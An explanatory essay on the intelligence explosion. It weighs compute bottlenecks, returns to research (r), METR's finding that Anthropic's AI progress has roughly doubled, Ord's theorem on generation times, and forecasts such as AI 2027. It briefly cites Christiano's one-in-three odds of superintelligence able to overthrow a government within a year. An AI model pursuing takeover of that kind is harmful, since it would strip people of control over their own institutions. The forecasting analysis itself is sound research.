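Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an argument that takes its value of σ from manufacturing, where one study of American factories estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. In a simple model that weights researchers and computing power equally, this value implies that even unlimited superintelligent researchers, using the same chips, could never make AI software improve more than about six times as fast as it does today.

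Forethought considers a limit below ten implausible, because researchers with unlimited time to think could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. This is a judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. But the evidence from factories is also weak, because the ratio of labour to capital in those studies typically varies only about twofold, while AI labour would grow by many factors of ten in an intelligence explosion.

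Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could get much more from the same chips. This effect would be left out of a model that includes only the number of researchers.

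There is also some experimental evidence that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems conduct experimental research, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 performed better when it used more computation to think. In the setting with the most thinking, it often predicted numerical results before running its experiments and listed the conditions under which it would stop them. This doesn't establish how many experiments thinking could replace.

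Forethought also argues that a shortage of large experiments can't be a hard limit, because it would have slowed progress already. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments at that scale, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a milder limit, because growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden its effect.

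Another reply is that AI companies may not need every method of improving software to keep working. If large experiments stopped producing progress, companies might still improve their training data or the tools that AI systems use. Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that computing power would become a serious constraint only late in an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

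Even this mild limit could matter earlier than that conclusion implies. With an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights, the first doubling of AI labour makes research about 40% faster. Once labour has grown a thousandfold, another doubling makes it only about 14% faster. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles AI labour and makes the next doubling 20% harder, progress speeds up at first but is slowing down by the time labour has grown a thousandfold. Experiments that need less compute could prevent this, provided that small experiments remain useful. Whether the improvements that matter most carry over from small models to large ones is a central disagreement, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

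Experiments inside AI companies could test this directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest checking whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues propose cheaper versions, such as using AI researchers instead of people. The cheapest would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

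## Evidence from research inside AI companies

AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, so those companies' records can show whether progress has sped up. The records are better evidence on that question than the history of chips or corn. They are less useful for measuring how quickly AI gets harder to improve, because the companies have added researchers, chips and AI help at the same time.

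### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and computing power for training. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

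The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment, which found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this is because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

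The doubling also depends on the index. A scale that gave half as much credit for every point above the best score of October 2025 would show almost no acceleration. There is no good reason to prefer that scale, but nobody has shown that a point at the top of the index is worth the same as a point lower down. The newest models also already do very well on many of the tests, which leaves less room to measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

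METR guessed that AI help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. On a simple reading, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help, rather than twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. It also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

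Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful for judging difficulty. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

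### Other explanations for the acceleration

OpenAI's models went through a similar change earlier, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Their scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast around mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models were introduced. AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) weren't yet good enough to explain this. Scores for Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's acceleration might just be the result of starting large-scale reasoning training later.

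Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. METR also accepts that factors other than AI help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But its reasons for thinking that AI help now sustains the faster pace are redacted, so readers can't decide between the two explanations from the public data.

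AI help raises research capacity, whereas a new training method that lets researchers make many gains with less effort lowers difficulty, at least until they have used up those gains.

A single large jump could also account for some of the change, which would still leave an acceleration, but a smaller one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with a sudden jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

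Computing power may matter more than METR's 80% suggests, because companies use chips for research experiments as well as for training. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them a matching increase in experiments. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

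Quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and computing power makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when the extra computing power is counted. This matters for a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips stays fixed, so researchers couldn't run the extra experiments that more computing power allows.

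### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

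In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the report was less definite. The confidential version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the twofold threshold.

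At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thought progress had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence for that than it may sound, because it relies partly on a forecast. The company has seen the redacted data, so its forecast deserves some weight, but outsiders can't tell how much. Both conditions concern the speed of progress and its cause, so a company could meet them whether its next improvement was harder or easier to find than the last.

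### What AI can do in research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, found that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

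Doubling the success rate doesn't double research output. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes one. If the agent fails, the person then does the task themselves. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes 3.3 hours on average. At 46% it takes 2.6 hours, and at 79% it takes 1.6. In this example, the change since March would have turned a small loss of time into a saving of about 13%. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't describe research as a whole.

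An earlier report with the same main title, published by OpenAI in September, shows how fast the use of agents has grown. Until June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and in the November report the figure was $2,400. Research output almost certainly didn't quadruple too. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time.

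People still provided most of the direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Judgement was also the weak point when Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A system with this last weakness would gain much less from generating a thousand proposals, because it might not recognise the best one.

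Epoch's tasks include analysing data centres, so they are only a rough guide to research on training methods. They are better evidence of how well index scores track useful work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on these tasks. If models with similar index scores can differ that much in useful work, a rise in the index is a poor measure of growth in research capacity.

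### From faster researchers to faster progress

Estimates of how much faster AI makes researchers vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents more than double a researcher's output. The calculation relies on new code being as good and as concise as older code, which is doubtful if AI writes more lines for the same job. Kwa presented the conclusion as a personal opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

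Staff give much higher figures. According to Cotra, people at Anthropic informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports have been unreliable. A May review by METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the true multiplier at about 1.55, when some staff estimates were around four.

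Even an accurate figure for how much faster researchers work wouldn't measure the speed-up in AI progress, which also depends on chips. Redwood Research estimated that researchers working four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. Cotra worked backwards from METR's result. Suppose better software accounts for two thirds of ordinary progress and more computing power for the rest. For overall progress to go twice as fast, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiments grow no faster than usual, labour has to increase by a factor of 2.5 squared, or about six. Cotra's own range for this factor was four to nine.

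She then raised the estimate to about ten because improvements get harder to find. Suppose that, at the old pace, they get twice as hard to find every year, and hiring and new chips double research capacity every year, so progress stays steady. If AI help doubles the pace, the company makes two years of progress in one, and difficulty quadruples every year. Hiring and chips still only double capacity, so the contribution from AI has to double every year to maintain the new pace. A one-off boost would gradually fade.

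### Why faster progress doesn't reveal difficulty

The speed of progress is P/D, research capacity divided by difficulty. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, this ratio has doubled, but many different combinations of changes in P and D could double it. In the table, capacity is measured in researcher-years per year and difficulty in researcher-years per point on some index.

| | Capacity, P | Difficulty, D | Points per year |
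|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| This year, if difficulty stayed the same | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| This year, if difficulty doubled | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| This year, if difficulty halved | 100 | 5 | 20 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell whether improvements got harder, got easier or stayed the same.

Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on why capacity grew. Suppose that, in the case where difficulty doubled and capacity quadrupled, new staff and chips supplied one doubling of capacity and better AI supplied the other. The company then stops adding staff and chips. Over the next equal stretch of progress, better AI doubles capacity to 800 and difficulty doubles to 40, so progress stays at 20 points a year instead of accelerating. If better AI had supplied the whole fourfold increase and did so again, capacity would reach 1,600 and progress would double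 to 40 points a year.

AI companies have rarely held any research input constant. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. Safety restrictions did temporarily reduce one input that month, when OpenAI limited its Astra models to more secure environments. Computing power for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of that computing power went to other models instead. This fits the view that experiments are scarce, but it isn't strong evidence, since a company would find some use for expensive chips even if the extra experiments were worth little.

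One could try to estimate the change in difficulty by comparing growth in research capacity with the speedup in software progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, a 12-fold increase in labour multiplies capacity by √12, or about 3.5. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, difficulty must have risen about 40% more than ordinary growth in staff and chips offset. But if labour really grew only fourfold, capacity only doubled, and difficulty fell by 20% on the same basis. The staff estimates are too unreliable to show whether difficulty rose or fell on this measure.

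*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If that assessment is right, difficulty wasn't yet outgrowing capacity at Anthropic in October 2026, but it could still have been rising exponentially.

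### Measurements that would separate capacity from difficulty

AI companies each publish different statistics, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and few of them help to separate P from D. The paper argues that the most valuable thing to measure is how fast efficiency improves and how that rate responds to research effort. Companies could do this with records and models they already have.

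To measure capacity, a company could give each new model the same research problems and the same computing power, including chips for experiments. Because these stay fixed, any improvement in the results comes from the model. Published discoveries are poor test problems because newer models may have read the answers. A company could instead use its own unpublished discoveries and measure how much computing power a model needs to make each one, starting from what researchers knew beforehand.

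An AI company could measure difficulty by keeping a team's researchers and tools the same and recording the effort needed for a fixed gain, such as a 10% cut in the computation required to train a model of a given quality. The team would have to keep using last year's AI system. Suppose it needed 50 days for such a gain last year and needs 75 days for the next one, with the same budget for experiments. Difficulty has then risen 1.5-fold. If a similar team with the newest AI system needs only 25 days, better AI help has tripled capacity, and progress is twice as fast as last year.

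The second team must have the same budget for experiments as the first. If it also had more chips, and those chips doubled its capacity, better AI would have raised capacity only 1.5-fold. That would only match the rise in difficulty, so progress would stop speeding up once the supply of chips stopped growing.

A single comparison would be unreliable, because one lucky idea could save a team weeks. Companies could reduce this problem by recording every proposed improvement, the labour and computing power spent testing it, and the gain if it worked. Stockfish's record of tests is an example. With several years of records, a company could also check whether difficulty rises exponentially or faster.

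## How difficulty assumptions change forecasts

AI companies publish little that separates difficulty from research capacity, so anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion has to assume how steeply difficulty will rise. A modest change in that assumption can change the forecast from months to years.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed and no researcher duplicates another's work (λ = 1). The first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. If the returns ratio is r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, while research capacity doubles. Each doubling therefore multiplies the pace of progress by

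2/2^(1/r) = 2^(1−1/r)

When r is 2, the pace rises by about 41% with each doubling (a factor of √2), so the second doubling takes 0.71 months and the third takes half a month. In general, each doubling takes q = 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. Unless q is exactly 1, the first ten take

1 + q + q² + … + q⁹ = (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q) months

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
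|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less | 3.3 months | 3 days |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 months | 2 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 19% more | 24.6 months | 11.6 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years | 87,000 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take about half a year if r = 1.2 and about two years if r = 0.8. The next ten doublings take two months if r = 1.2 and more than eleven years if r = 0.8.

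Progress that slows down can still produce large early gains. At r = 0.8, software becomes about 114 times as efficient in the first year, 8 times in the second and 4 times in the third. Even at r = 0.5, the first year brings a 13-fold gain. If efficiency doubled every six months before AI took over the research, progress at r = 0.8 would take 26 months to slow to that pace. By then, software would be about 1,300 times as efficient as at the start.

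Duplicated work and scarce chips make r matter less over this range. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a more general rule, in which each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r−1))

times as long as the last. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers suddenly doubles. Their median for p is 0.3. They get it by multiplying 0.6, for duplicated work, by 0.5, because they assume that labour provides only half of what research needs and experiments provide the rest. Ten doublings then take 6.5 months at r = 2 and 12.8 months at r = 0.8, instead of 3.3 and 24.6. Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down much more gradually.

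### How long each round takes

These formulas assume that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, AI often improves in rounds, in which researchers find a better design, train a new system and use it to help develop the next one. The generation time is the length of one round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this neglected quantity determines whether growth can be singular.

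Ord's theorem says that a process that advances in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the rounds, continued forever, add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to an infinite time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite. If the lengths add up to a finite time, infinitely many rounds happen within that time, and intelligence passes every level if the gains add up without limit.

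An endless series of rounds takes a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ months, and so on, add up to two months. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ months, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number of months.

Larger gains per round can't produce a singularity if the rounds don't shorten fast enough. Suppose every round takes a month and squares the technology level, so it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. These rounds contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls towards zero. Growth is super-exponential, but the technology level is still finite after any number of months, so a falling doubling time doesn't by itself show that growth is heading for a singularity.

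The theorem barely constrains how fast progress will be in the near future. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies the technology level, A, by 2^A. In the other, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, but adds only 1/n. Only the second is singular, reaching infinity after about 100 units of time. Yet if both start at 1, the first passes 10⁶⁰⁰ within four rounds, or about two units of time, while the second has only just passed 3. Ruling out a singularity is therefore no reason to expect slow progress. Ord adds that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress, which could already be dangerous.

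### A minimum generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a new technology for printing chips. Improving a model's main training takes months, and rewriting the software that lets a model use tools takes seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI that kept rewriting its own tools without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of useful improvements.

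A minimum generation time can have little effect at first and a large one later. If r = 2, each round produces one doubling, and no round can be shorter than a quarter of a month, then the first five rounds take 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 months, and every later round takes 0.25. The minimum raises the time for the first ten doublings from 3.3 months to 4.1, and the time for the next ten from three days to two and a half months.

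Without the minimum doubling time, software would become infinitely efficient after 3.4 months. With it, growth settles into a steady exponential in which software becomes 16 times as efficient every month. If the minimum were one month, ten doublings would take ten months whether r was 1, 2 or 5.

This example allows only one doubling per round. At r = 2, research capacity keeps growing faster than difficulty, so developers might fit two doublings into a round, and later four. Growth would then keep accelerating but would never become singular.

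### The phases of an explosion

Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion, assuming a minimum time per generation of AI and a limit on intelligence. At first, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches the limit.

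This trajectory assumes that each round improves AI by the same percentage, so research capacity must grow at least as fast as difficulty. If r is below 1, rounds get longer once AI does all the research. The fast exponential phase then never happens, and progress slows from the high speed that automation brought.

Ord recommends that companies measure generation times carefully, and suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report them. This is sensible because a developer can time a round of training much more easily than it can estimate r, and the result would show how much shorter rounds could become.

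### Where progress might level off

People often assume that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several limits that could stop it earlier:

- The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm.
- The available training data may lack information that some skills require.
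- The first system may have flaws that stall the process early.

A system could also become too large or complex to keep improving, much as Good worried that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

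Unlike a ceiling on intelligence, a limit on speed lets AI keep improving. The improvement is exponential if only the percentage growth rate is capped, and linear if the absolute gain per year is capped.

### Will progress speed up?

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson start from an r of roughly 1 to 4, based on past progress, and lower it to 0.5 to 2 because the stock of chips would stay fixed. In the simple case at the start of this section, ten doublings would take anywhere from 3.3 months to 85 years across that range. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

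Much of this range comes from uncertainty about bottlenecks. Eth and Davidson expect r to be near the low end if progress needs large experiments, and near the high end if methods that use little compute, such as better prompts and tools, can produce large improvements.

They also consider training time, since the main training of a leading model can take months. They expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. For example, if better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. They argue that training time could eventually approach zero if each round of training were somewhat shorter than the last.

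Ord expects training time to stop falling at some minimum. People could still disagree about this even if they agreed on r, because the disagreement is about generation time. It matters most for how an explosion ends, because rounds could become much shorter before reaching the minimum.

### How fast and how far?

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their model keeps computing power fixed and assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand the results. It has four uncertain inputs:

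| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, which allows for duplicated work and scarce experiments | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 through several adjustments. They start with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers, and raise it to 4 to account for techniques applied after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect returns to get worse by 2030.

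Whether the median is above or below 1 depends on the adjustment for capability. Without it, the same steps give about 0.86 even before the final subtraction. The evidence for the adjustment is thin, because it comes partly from small machine-learning experiments and partly from studies of human productivity. The adjustment concerns research capacity, or how much more research a more capable AI can do.

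The distance to the ceiling is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ calculations, and they estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. On those figures, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

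They then guess that the best possible training would be more efficient than human learning by another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, partly because a brain learns from limited and often irrelevant experience and its connections can change only in response to nearby signals. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, which they count as 6 to 16 years of progress because the effective computing power behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. For comparison, they cite a historical gain of about two factors of ten over three years.

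In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, so difficulty rises faster than exponentially. With every input at its median, r falls below 1 after seven or eight doublings, when progress is only about 15% faster than at the start.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that better software would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not more than ten. They estimate that about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 from o3, an early reasoning model.

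A simple calculation shows how much of this comes from the initial speed-up. They assume that software has provided half of recent AI progress and more computing power the other half. With computing power fixed, software must therefore advance six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to produce ten. The last column gives the chance that the initial speed-up alone is large enough, if the pace never changes and there is no ceiling.

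| Progress at recent rates | Time it takes | Chance in their simulations | Chance if the pace never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the results are almost the same as if r were always 1, because the simulations that speed up roughly cancel out those that slow down. The assumptions about difficulty matter much more for short bursts. They double the chance of three years of progress in four months, and ten years of progress in four months is impossible unless progress accelerates.

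The initial speed-up is therefore a crucial input, and the evidence for it is weak. Five researchers' direct estimates of the overall effect implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, while their estimates of separate sources of improvement implied 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

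That concern has become more pressing, since METR's assessment found that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. Davidson and Houlden also simulate a gradual build-up to full automation and report that their broad conclusion still holds. It also holds when they allow for retraining, but in that version training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum. A minimum like Ord's would mostly affect the fastest simulations.

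### AI 2027

Davidson and Houlden describe *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, as relying less on r and more on how long people would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI. The forecasters then estimate how much AI would speed up the work. If people needed ten years for a stage and AI made research 20 times as fast, the stage would take six months.

Difficulty affects the forecast through the estimate of how long people would need for each stage. If later stages are harder, people should need longer for them. This approach avoids putting all of AI progress on one scale, but it requires judging how long people would take to build something that nobody has built.

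In *AI 2027*'s median forecast, AI takes eight months to go from matching the best human programmers to being a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more months to reach superintelligence in every intellectual field. Davidson and Houlden say this is roughly equivalent to ten years of progress in 13 months, and they give about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster.

Research capacity could explain much of the difference. *AI 2027* estimates that an AI with superhuman coding ability would make research five times as fast and a superhuman AI researcher would make it 417 times as fast, even after allowing for limited computing power. Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up is at most 32, though it applies to a less capable system. Someone who expects better research judgement to have such a large effect can forecast a very fast explosion even if difficulty rises steeply.

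### The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo

In November 2026, Ege Erdil, who led the study that estimated r for computer chess, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning.

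Erdil's 20% is the chance of such an explosion before 2029, which is different from the chance that r is above 1. AI has to take over enough of the research in time, and progress then has to go fast enough and far enough. For example, someone who gave a 25% chance of automation in time and an 80% chance of an explosion after that would also get 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so much of their disagreement could be about when AI will be able to do the research rather than what would happen next.

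Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that an intelligence explosion would continue for more than one factor of ten in algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden themselves expect at least several factors of ten. In their model, this is a disagreement about how soon r falls, whether because of a nearby ceiling or because some other input runs short.

The two views are closer if "explosion" means only the period when progress is accelerating. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, that period covers seven or eight doublings, or about two factors of ten. Much of the progress they forecast comes afterwards, when software is still improving quickly but the rate of improvement is no longer increasing.

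Erdil's forecast has also changed. Metacast's April 2025 podcast listing, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gave his expected date for human-level AI as 2045 or later.

Patel, the host of the debate, has also shortened an earlier forecast. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks automated research will then compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

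This forecast claims both that AI will soon be able to do the research and that difficulty won't rise quickly enough to stop it. Patel's evidence includes rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, which is weaker evidence about problems that are harder to check.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a forecast with an even shorter deadline in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows development down. We can't infer his assumptions about difficulty from this probability alone, because a high r with late automation could give the same number as a low r with early automation and a large initial speed-up.

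### Why one value of r isn't enough

A forecast based on a single value of r can look far more precise than it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency returns, which correspond to r once AI does all the research, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple case with a first doubling of one month, ten doublings would take about eight months at the central estimate, about 300 years at the low end of the interval, and about 2.9 months at the high end.

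Knowing the starting value of r precisely would not be enough for a long forecast, because r may change. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and either stays there or falls by 0.05 with each doubling, as it might when approaching a ceiling. The table compares these two cases, again with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a month.

| | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r stays at 1.2 | 6.3 months | 2 months |
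| r falls by 0.05 with each doubling | 8.6 months | Almost 200 years |

A forecaster who cares only about the first year could reasonably focus more on the initial speed-up and the shortest possible generation time. Anyone who wants to know how far an explosion would go needs a range for the initial value of r and a range for how quickly r falls.
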